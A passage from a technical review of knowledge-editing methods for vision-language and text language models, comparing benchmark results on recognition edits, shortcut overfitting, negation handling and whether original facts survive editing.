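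Stricter scoring makes the failures look worse. *Hybrid-DMKG* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended VLKEB's questions into chains of two to five steps and scored complete answers, accepting alternative names. In one case, the edit renames a picture of the musician Roy Bittan as Gustavo Santaolalla. The model must then get from the picture to Santaolalla, from him to Argentina, and from Argentina to Buenos Aires. On LLaVA, the final answer was correct 0.7% of the time after MEND, 6.6% after SERAC and 38.9% with IKE. When every step had to be correct, IKE's score fell to 16.4%, and MEND and SERAC scored zero. Yuan and colleagues don't report how well an unedited model does on real pictures of the new entities, so it's unclear how much of the failure comes from the edits.

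### CulturalBind: correcting real mistakes

CulturalBind, the benchmark by Nikandrou and colleagues, teaches a model the correct names for pictures it has failed to recognise. This avoids a problem with counterfactual edits, which leave questions without defined answers. The correct names also don't contradict the pictures, so such a conflict can't cause the model to reject the edits.

The benchmark covers kinds of things, such as dishes, instruments and festivals, rather than named individuals. Nikandrou and colleagues took them from two existing datasets and kept categories with many real examples and a recognisable appearance, which included types of musical instrument but excluded individual railway stations. Each concept needed at least two images. GPT-5.2 removed images that contained the concept's name as text or did not represent it well, and the researchers discarded another 96 by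 hand. That left 3,216 images of 1,090 concepts from 14 regions. Food and drink make up nearly 40% of the concepts.

GPT-5.2 also wrote questions from each concept's Wikipedia page. Some are about the concept's appearance, and others cover background facts that a picture can't show. The researchers tied the background questions to a picture by replacing the concept's name with a description, so "In which region is the nadaswaram commonly played at weddings?" became a question about "this wind instrument". They dropped questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture. EC-Bench's role questions were not filtered this way.

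Models often had information about concepts they couldn't recognise in pictures. Before any editing, Qwen3-VL-32B could describe 77.4% of the concepts from their names, but its recognition score was 36.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 39.7% on background questions that included the picture and the name, and 24.3% when a description replaced the name. An edit that made the model recognise the picture should recover some of that difference.

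#### Scores after one edit

Nikandrou and colleagues edited Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Besides the methods already described, they tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the correct name to its earlier mistake. They also tested two versions of WISE, which learn from either text or images when to apply an edit. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

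| Method | Reliability | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality | Text portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, vision connector | 98.7 | 22.6 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 100.0 | 70.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 70.1 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 19.1 |
| IKE | 96.8 | 96.4 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 20.7 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 85.9 | 89.6 | 80.8 | 17.8 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 21.3 |
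| WISE, text | 100.0 | 96.1 | 93.5 | 57.4 | 17.3 |
| WISE, image | 86.6 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 79.8 | 19.3 |

Text portability measures whether the model can describe the concept's appearance without a picture. Rebinding alone wouldn't raise the low scores, which Nikandrou and colleagues treat as a failure to integrate the edit. It changes what the model associates with the picture, but not what it knows about nadaswarams in text. Fine-tuning the connector can't affect text-only answers, so its score of 21.3% must also be the unedited model's score, and none of the methods improves on it.

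Image portability, which uses the background questions about the edited picture, is the better test of rebinding. The results don't include unedited scores for it, but GRACE's scores are a reasonable estimate of them. A model edited with GRACE gives the corrected name for only 2% to 3% of reworded questions about the same picture, so the edit should almost never affect the answer to a different question.

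| Method | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (close to unedited) | 15.0 | 17.0 | 19.4 |
| IKE | 17.4 | 23.2 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning, vision connector | 16.0 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 14.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| DPO | 14.2 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| MEND | 12.5 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| WISE, text | 8.0 | 14.2 | 7.6 |
| WISE, image | 10.5 | 15.2 | 8.2 |

IKE puts the correct name in the prompt, so its gains of 2 to 9 points suggest how much a model can improve once it has the name. That leaves little room for improvement, so the low scores alone are weak evidence that the edits failed. But fine-tuning the last language layer, DPO, MEND and WISE all score below the estimated baseline on all three models. Fine-tuning the connector is the only weight change that scores above it, by 1 to 4 points.

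A sample of answers before and after editing also shows little net change. On Qwen3-VL-4B, editing corrected 23 of 448 answers about the picture and made 29 others wrong. On the other two models, it corrected 75 of 857 and made 46 others wrong. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that late recognition may be partly responsible, because most of the methods edit the second half of the language model, possibly after the layers that recall facts.

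#### Many edits in a row

In practice, an editor would want to correct many mistakes in the same model. Nikandrou and colleagues applied up to 250 edits one after another, in five different orders. They left out IKE, which cannot accumulate edits, and MEND, whose editing network is trained for the original weights. Average scores for all the remaining methods had dropped sharply by 50 edits. GRACE and WISE with text examples seemed more stable, but only because they kept preserving unrelated answers while their success on the edits declined.

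When the edits were made by fine-tuning the last language layer, the final version of Qwen3-VL-4B gave the correct name for 54.4% of the most recent quarter of edits but only 19.2% of the earliest quarter, so later edits had overwritten earlier ones. With WISE and text examples, it scored 24.8% on the most recent quarter and 29.6% on the earliest, so the edits seem to have interfered with each other regardless of age. The researchers don't report portability for these runs because they had found it low throughout.

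#### A name link or an isolated label?

Suppose a model mistakes a nadaswaram for a shehnai, another wind instrument, and an edit corrects the name. The edit may have linked the new name to the shehnai or only to the picture's features. CulturalBind can't distinguish these two cases, because the model's answers to background questions can stay the same in both. Nikandrou and colleagues found that the answers mostly did stay the same.

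A text question about the shehnai, or a photograph of a real one, would show whether the edit only linked one name to another. CulturalBind includes neither test because its locality questions come from general collections. Both would be easy to add, since the dataset records each model's original wrong answer.

Image generality can also be used to test for a link between the old name and the new one. If the model had also mistaken the second nadaswaram for a shehnai, such a link would correct its answers for both pictures. If it had mistaken the second for a trumpet, the link would correct only the first answer. Comparing these cases would show whether the new name depends on the old mistake or on the visual features.

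### MC-MKE: matching the edit to the error

In MC-MKE, Zhang and colleagues use their split between recognition and textual facts to define three kinds of edit. The examples below start with a model that answers "Liverpool" when asked which club the footballer in a picture of Messi plays for.

| Edit | What the model is taught | Consistency test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The player in the picture is Messi, not Mac Allister | Picture question about his club: "Inter Miami" |
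| Textual fact | Messi plays for Inter Miami, not Liverpool | Picture question about his club: "Inter Miami" |
| Fact about the picture | Because of a transfer, the player in the picture plays for Inter Miami | Text question about Messi's club: "Inter Miami" |

The third edit gives a transfer as the reason for the new answer because, without it, the model might reasonably treat the picture as showing a different player.

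*Consistency* is the share of edits after which the model passes the test in the last column. It is narrower than VLKEB's portability, which covers other facts related to the edit, sometimes several steps away. Before the edit, the models could already give the relevant fact about each new entity when asked in text. According to the published 2025 version, they also had to recognise the new entity in a picture and give the fact from that picture. If so, the usual difficulty of recalling facts from pictures doesn't explain a failure after the edit. But the 2024 preprint describes a dataset of the same size and requires only the text answer for the new entity, so that explanation can't be fully ruled out.

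The next table shows consistency, in percent, after fine-tuning either the module that connects the vision encoder to the language model or the language model's last layer. Each cell gives the connecting module's score first.

| Model | Recognition edits | Textual edits | Edits to facts about the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 38.1 / 9.1 | 87.6 / 90.4 | 76.4 / 86.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 16.7 / 8.7 | 31.7 / 91.2 | 24.1 / 84.3 |
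| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.6 / 10.6 | 12.0 / 98.8 | 5.0 / 98.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an editor should change the vision side to fix recognition errors and the language model to fix errors in textual facts. The evidence is better for recognition edits, because the test answer ("Inter Miami") differs from the answer the edit trains ("Messi"), so a model can't pass by repeating the trained answer.

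In the other two kinds of edit, the answers are identical, so a model that answered "Inter Miami" to every question would get a perfect consistency score. Zhang and colleagues warn that high consistency with low locality may come from overfitting. Locality was below 5% after all the language-model edits in those two columns. Their consistency scores of 84% to 99% are therefore weak evidence that the model applied a new fact to the person it recognised.

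Small differences should be interpreted cautiously, even for recognition edits. When MEND edited the vision side of MiniGPT-v2, the model gave the new name only 7.6% of the time but passed 11.4% of the consistency tests. It must have passed some of those tests even though the edit had failed, perhaps because common answers such as "English" are easy to guess.

### From text edits to questions about images

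A textual edit changes the facts a model stores about an entity without changing which pictures the model recognises as that entity. If the model retrieves facts about a picture through the entity it recognises, its answers about the picture should also reflect the new fact.

*Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a text-only edit carries over to questions about images, using 1,324 cases. In one case, the edit changes the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* to William Gibson, and the model then has to name the author from a picture of the book. *Stability* measures whether the model still answers correctly when the picture shows another book, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

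| Method | New answer, text question | New answer, picture question | Stability, picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |

Fine-tuning seems to transfer almost perfectly, but its low stability suggests that the question alone triggers the edited answer. Editing with pictures lowered stability further, to 6.5% after fine-tuning and 14.4% after MEND.

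ROME has the highest stability but scores 67 points lower on the picture questions than on the text questions. Its edits depend on the subject's name, and a picture may not produce an internal state similar to the one the name produces. The images were also chosen for their relevance to the subject, not for whether LLaVA recognised them, so some of the gap may simply come from LLaVA failing to recognise the subject.

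To look for a cause, Fang and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to each answer. They varied each neuron from zero to its normal value and added up its effect on the probability of the right answer. Let $N_{SO}$ be the important neurons for the text question and $N_{IO}$ those for the picture question. Their measure of overlap is

$$M_1 = \frac{|N_{SO} \cap N_{IO}|}{|N_{IO}|}.$$

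ROME's edits carried over to the picture question 75.7% of the time when the overlap was at least 0.15, but only 1.5% of the time when it was at most 0.05. This fits the idea that an edit transfers when both questions use the same route to the fact. But overlap might also be higher because the model recognised the picture, so the comparison doesn't prove that shared neurons cause the transfer. Fine-tuning succeeded more than 99% of the time in both groups, as expected if the question alone triggers the new answer.

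### From text edits to generated images

The gap is even larger when the model has to show the new fact in a picture. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, studied models that both answer questions and generate images. In one example, they teach a model that apples are blue, then ask it for a picture of an apple without mentioning colour. Their benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 edited subjects, and another vision-language model judges the pictures.

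The best overall result came from PMET, a method related to MEMIT, on the model BLIP3o-4B. Its edits succeeded in text 76.3% of the time, but only 18.5% of the generated pictures showed the new fact. For facts about relations, such as a person's occupation, the success rate in text reached 91.9% with another editor and model, while 13.2% of the pictures were correct.

The switch to images explains only part of this gap. The text score checks only the first token of the answer to the edit's own prompt. When Gao and colleagues changed that prompt to place the subject in a realistic scene, text success for visual attributes fell by roughly 70%. Many of the edits therefore failed to carry over even to other text prompts.

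Having the model write out the relevant fact before drawing helped, but unevenly. With PMET, correct pictures rose from 9.7% to 28.3% on Ovis-U1 but only from 18.5% to 19.3% on BLIP3o-4B. Both models wrote the new fact in a little over half of cases, so many of the remaining errors came after the model had written it. Some facts are also hard to draw, and shapes are the hardest of the visual attributes. Putting the new fact directly in the image prompt would show how often each model can draw it.

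*MoKus* (2026) gives examples of text edits that do change generated images. The prompt "the favorite instrument of Ludwig van Beethoven" produced a portrait of Beethoven before an edit and the instrument named in the edit afterwards. Part of the difference from UniKE's results may be that this prompt is a direct query for the edited fact, whereas UniKE's prompts mention only the subject or scene.

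## Shortcuts in text-only editing

Edits also fail in text alone, where there is no image to misrecognise. An edited model may give the new answer to the edited question without treating it as a fact, much as a model edited on an image may say "Joseph Cotten" while still recognising Jack Webb.

Editors usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, $(s, r, o)$, such as (Microsoft, founded by, Bill Gates). An edit replaces the object with a target $o^*$:

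$$(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*).$$

To make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the editor puts the subject and relation into a prompt, "Microsoft was founded by", and adjusts the model until "Steve Jobs" is the most probable continuation. The model might learn a fact about Microsoft that it can use to answer other questions. Or it might learn a shortcut that ties the words "Steve Jobs" directly to "Microsoft", to the phrase "founded by", or to the whole prompt. As with image edits, the training objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

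A tie to the subject resembles a name link, and a tie to the relation resembles a question trigger. The resemblance is only partial, because a text edit is supposed to change one of the model's answers about Microsoft, while the Webb edit shouldn't change any text answer about Webb.

### Editing overfit

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) named the fault *editing overfit* in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* and built EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 counterfactual edits, to test for it. Its overfitting questions mention or imply the edit's subject or relation, but the edit's target is never the correct answer. For example, after the edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model has to say which college the founder of Microsoft attended. It should name a college Jobs attended, but it answers "Steve Jobs".

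The table shows the average probability, in percent, that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, assigns to the edit's target. The Microsoft questions are examples of each type of question in the benchmark.

| Question | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27 | 42.51 | 3.94 | 41.03 | 25.80 |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63 | 37.50 | 12.09 | 54.15 | 33.45 |
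| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31 | 56.46 | 13.33 | 2.51 | 0.95 |
| Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 4.60 | 77.43 | 36.31 | 26.13 | 18.30 |

ROME and MEMIT store the new fact under the subject's name, and in the first three rows mentioning the subject raises the target's probability. The Amazon question, which shares only the relation, has little effect. Fine-tuning raises the target's probability in every row. MEND's effect looks milder in the first three rows, but its edits carried over to reworded questions only 54% of the time, so many of them had barely worked. Ye and colleagues later found the same difference between ROME and fine-tuning in the Llama-3.1-8B tests described above.

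In the last row, the sentence before the question already contains the target, so even an unedited model may repeat it. Unedited Llama-2-7B gives the target a probability of 16.42% on these questions. IKE similarly puts the new fact in the prompt, which fits the earlier explanation of why it causes entity identity confusion without changing any weights.

Calling ROME's edits "overfit" is slightly misleading. By Geirhos and colleagues' distinction, they are shortcuts, because they work well on new inputs of a familiar kind but fail when the kind of question changes. After an edit, the model assigns the target a higher probability than the old answer for 99.27% of reworded questions.

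ROME's edits have some of the intended effect. On questions like the one about the college, they raise the probability of the correct new answer from 5.20% to 17.96% and lower that of the old answer from 12.61% to 3.65%. But the model usually gives the edit's target a higher probability than the answer that follows from it.

EC-Bench has comparable questions about pictures, such as where the man in the photograph died. It scores how closely the answer matches "Los Angeles" but doesn't record how often the model answers "Joseph Cotten". Recording that, as EVOKE does for text, would help show whether low new-binding scores come from the model repeating the trained name or answering with facts about Webb.

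#### Too much attention to the subject

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the correct answer to such questions was more probable than the edit's target. On GPT-J, the share fell from 79.73% to 11.94% after editing with ROME. The usual locality questions, which ask where other landmarks are, barely detected this damage, and their score fell only from 82.43% to 79.45%. Image benchmarks also miss this kind of damage when their locality questions never mention the old entity.

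Wang and colleagues trace the fault to some attention heads in the middle and upper layers, which, at the end of the prompt, draw too heavily on the edited subject and too little on the rest of the question. To test this, they replaced the edited model's attention weights with the original model's across ten layers. The target's probability fell by 54% on one type of question and by 90% on another, so the changed attention is a cause of the fault. They also reduced the fault, with almost no loss of efficacy, by adding a training penalty that limits such changes.

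Excess attention to an edited signal can't explain all the image results. It can't have produced the 99.1% confusion score in EC-Bench's fine-tuning of LLaVA, because that edit acts after the last attention block. Editing earlier layers also may not reliably prevent shortcuts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ROME edits layer 5 of GPT-J, an early layer, and still creates a strong tie between the subject and the target.

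### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues first tried several standard remedies for overfitting. Limiting the size of the weight changes reduced the overfitting, but the edits then often failed on reworded questions. Editing many facts at once made little difference, since each fact still had only one example. Adding reworded versions of each edit made MEMIT worse on every type of question except reworded ones, probably because each rewording again paired the subject and relation with the target. Adding other facts about the subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, helped.

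Adding more photographs of Webb labelled "Joseph Cotten" would be the image equivalent of adding rewordings, and could strengthen a name link. Adding text questions about Webb with their original answers, the remedy mentioned earlier, would be the equivalent of adding other facts.

Their own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model as a guide. If the prompt begins "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", an unedited model can often use that information without any change to its weights. LTI trains the edited model to process the plain prompt as the unedited model processes the prompt with the extra sentence. ROME normally searches for a new value to store under "Microsoft" that makes the target probable. With LTI, the search minimises

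$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}.$$

The first term compares the two models' internal states at the last token of the subject, in a layer after the edit. The second compares their probabilities for the next token. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third rewards a higher probability for the target, as in ordinary ROME. The second term discourages the edit from making the target much more probable than it would be for a model given the new fact in its prompt. Without that term, LTI did about as badly as ordinary ROME.

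The next table gives the main results on GPT-J, in percent.

| Measure | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question: target more probable than old answer | 15.47 | 99.27 | 96.27 |
| College question: probability of the target | 0.27 | 41.03 | 11.12 |
| College question: probability of the correct answer | 5.20 | 17.96 | 17.17 |
| College question: correct answer more probable than target | 94.16 | 34.91 | 69.83 |
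| Other facts about the subject: correct answer more probable than target | 80.35 | 6.77 | 28.38 |

LTI makes the wrong answer to the college question much less probable and reduces generality slightly, but it doesn't make the right answer any more probable. Zhang and colleagues argue that overfitting suppresses correct answers. If that were the main problem here, lowering the target's probability by 30 percentage points should have raised the correct answer's. On other facts about the subject, the correct answer's probability recovers slightly, from 1.80% to 3.52%, but that is only about half its original 6.95%.

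The benefit is smaller on Llama-2-7B, where LTI lowers the target's probability on the college-type questions from 21.66% to 15.55% after a ROME edit. On Llama-3.1-8B, lowering MEMIT's learning rate worked better than adding LTI.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used EVOKE to test a newer remedy, *REACT*, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. REACT shifts the model's hidden states instead of changing its weights, and does so only when a classifier judges that the edit is relevant. It gave the target a lower probability than fine-tuning, MEND, MEMIT and two other methods did, though the comparison didn't include LTI. The probability of the correct answer was only moderate, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to REACT's deliberately cautious design. Like LTI, REACT seems better at suppressing the wrong answer than at producing the right one.

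An image version of LTI could train the model to process Webb's photograph as the unedited model would after reading "Imagine that this is Joseph Cotten". The prompted model would be a less reliable guide here than it is in text, because it could use Cotten's name from the prompt while still recognising Webb in the photograph, as IKE's results suggest. The training also wouldn't show the model how to answer a text question about Webb.

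### Does the edited model notice "not"?

A model that has learned a fact should complete a negated statement of it differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, use an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it often gives the same answer for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

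They also ran the test in reverse, teaching the model that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English and then giving it both prompts. If the model takes account of "not", it should produce "English" when the edit and the prompt match, and rarely when they differ. The experiment covered nine methods related to ROME and MEMIT, four datasets and two models. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B produced the exact target after MEMIT, in percent.

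| Dataset | Taught "is", prompt "is" | Taught "is", prompt "is not" | Taught "is not", prompt "is not" | Taught "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The strangest result is in the last column, where a model taught that something is *not* true asserts that same thing 81.5% of the time on Multi-CounterFact.

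This happens partly because of where these methods make the edit. They store the new value under the model's internal state at the last token of the subject. A language model processes text from left to right, so that state can't depend on words that come later. In the Darrieux example, the state at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so it retrieves the same edited value. Only later processing can take "not" into account, and the edit doesn't train it to do so.

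Adding LTI to MEMIT barely helps. With Llama-3-8B on Multi-CounterFact, the model still gives the target for 66.9% of negated prompts, compared with 69.4% without LTI. With Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, LTI lowers efficacy from 93.4% to 65.0%, though the use of settings chosen for other models may partly explain the drop.

#### How complete is the collapse?

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. Their own results for Wiki-CounterFact contradict this. On Llama-3-8B, the nine methods produce the target for only 4.2% to 8.2% of the negated prompts, compared with 65.1% to 78.3% of the plain ones. The word "not" clearly changes the output there. (The paper's text describes this dataset's scores on mismatched prompts as usually higher than the others, but the tables show the opposite.)

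A looser score on the same dataset counts the target whenever it is more probable than the old answer, even if the model would produce something else. By that measure, the negated scores are between 76.2% and 81.2%. So the edit still usually makes the target more probable than the old answer, but after "not" the model usually produces some other continuation. This could reflect an understanding of negation, or just that an ordinary phrase often follows "is not" in the model's training data. The exact score can't distinguish these explanations.

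The experiment also needs a control from before the edit, which Liu and colleagues' negation results don't include. If an unedited model often completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it would be ignoring negation even for facts it had learned in ordinary training. The edited model's similar mistake with the new fact would then come from how the model already handled negation, rather than from the edit.

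The unedited model might also complete the negated prompt with "English", which would be correct because Darrieux's mother tongue was French. If it did so often, some of the edited model's apparent failures would be correct answers that the model already gave before the edit. This is more likely for languages than for relations with many possible answers. Recording how often the unedited model gives the old answer, and how often it gives the target, would settle both points.

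The number of edits also differs. EC-Bench tests each edit separately, while Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the same model, in batches of 100. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that editing a model's weights consistently damages its core abilities. They attribute this to directions in the model's internal representations that normally carry very weak signals, which even a small change can overwhelm. This general damage might make a model worse at handling negation. Repeating the four combinations after a single edit would show how much of the effect comes from accumulated edits.

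#### Negation in image edits

The same test would be easy to adapt to the Webb edit, with prompts such as "The actor in this image is not". The results might differ from those for text-only edits. When EC-Bench fine-tunes LLaVA's last layer, the edit acts on the state at the end of the prompt, which already reflects the whole question, including any "not". The edit could therefore depend on negation, although nothing in its single training example requires it to. If the model answered "Joseph Cotten" both with and without "not", that would show that the edit ignores part of the question, but not whether it is a name link or a question trigger.

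### True or false?

In their other test, Liu and colleagues check whether the model can use the new fact when the answer isn't the target. They show it the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and tell it to judge from its own knowledge and reply only "True" or "False". A model that has learned the edit should reply "True".

On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT produces the target for 93.4% of the plain prompts in Multi-CounterFact but scores 37.3% on the true-or-false test. On Llama-3-8B, its score falls from 98.2% on the plain prompts to 64.6% on the true-or-false test. The score of AlphaEdit, the best method on that model, falls from 95.6% to 76.5%. For many edits, producing the new answer and judging it to be true are evidently separate abilities.

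The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. Liu and colleagues exclude cases where the model replied "True" both before and after the edit, but keep those where it switched from "True" to "False". Suppose an unedited model wrongly answers "True" to 20 of 100 statements and, after the edit, answers "True" to a random half of all 100. Ten statements then get "True" both times and are excluded, leaving 40 successes out of 90, or 44% instead of 50%.

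The change of format may matter too. In the plain test the model only has to finish a sentence, while in the true-or-false test it sees the statement in a chat with instructions. Yang and colleagues found in their more realistic tests that adding an instruction can by itself lower an edit's success. Liu and colleagues could check for this by putting the original question in the same chat format.

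A good score would also be ambiguous. The statement contains both "Darrieux" and "English", so a model that had only linked those two words might accept it as plausible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests wouldn't guarantee that an edit rests on the meaning of the sentence.

EC-Bench's role question also avoids the target answer, "Joseph Cotten", because the model answers with a letter. A closer image equivalent would be to show the model the photograph and ask, "Is this man Joseph Cotten?" A "no" would mean that the edit had only changed the model's answers to questions that ask for a name. But a "yes" wouldn't establish rebinding, because a model that recognises Webb and wrongly associates him with Cotten's name could also answer yes. The role question can distinguish rebinding from that wrong association.

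### Old facts that survive the edit

A successful text edit should stop the old answer from influencing the model. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to the question alone but returns to the old one when certain other text precedes the question. In one test on Llama-3-8B, the old answer returned in 70.3% of cases after edits with PMET and 72.5% after edits with AlphaEdit, although these methods had efficacy scores of 94.9% and 100%. After edits with ROME and MEMIT, it returned in slightly more than half of cases.

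These percentages don't measure how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. They didn't use PMET or AlphaEdit to select cases, so the results do show that the problem isn't limited to those three methods.

The return of an old answer is also not always evidence of stored knowledge, because the added text mentions that answer and the model might be copying it. Xie and colleagues found that some attention heads in the later layers help to bring the old answer back. Switching them off after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. This effect could come from heads that retrieve a stored fact or from heads that copy from the prompt.

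Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All* because they left the question unchanged. They trained a single mask, a filter that removes a small part of the edited weights, and tested it on edits not used in training. On three models edited with ROME or MEMIT, the original answer again became more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of these edits. For ROME edits where the kind of relation was also absent from training, the figures were 77% on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2.

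The mask was trained on other facts, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. At least some information about the old facts must have remained in the edited models. The success of one mask across so many edits also suggests that the edits work in a similar way. According to Holmov and colleagues, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later attention layers give it too much weight, and the original fact no longer reaches the output. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

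The study concludes that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. Its results are stronger evidence that the original facts survive editing than that the edits suppress them. A model may store a fact in several layers, and ROME changes only one. It could erase what that layer contributes and still leave enough in other layers for the old answer to return. The study also does not establish whether fine-tuning and MEND behave the same way.

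In Holmov and colleagues' account, attention in the later layers helps the model produce the new answer, while in Xie and colleagues' experiments it helps bring back the old one. The findings are compatible because the prompts differ. Attention can carry the edited signal forward when the question stands alone, and it can carry information about the old answer when other text brings that answer up.

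If a model still associates Microsoft with Bill Gates after the text edit, it has kept an association that should have changed. After the Webb edit, however, the model should keep its facts about Webb and only stop linking the photograph to them. The closest image counterpart to a surviving text fact is therefore the old binding between the photograph and Webb.

Evidence from text can't show whether that binding survives, because the subject's name is already in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recognise anyone. But if text edits can add a stronger route to the new answer while leaving the old information in place, it is more plausible that image edits do the same. The argument that the binding survives is more direct for the default edits in EC-Bench, because they don't change the layers where LLaVA probably recognises the photograph.
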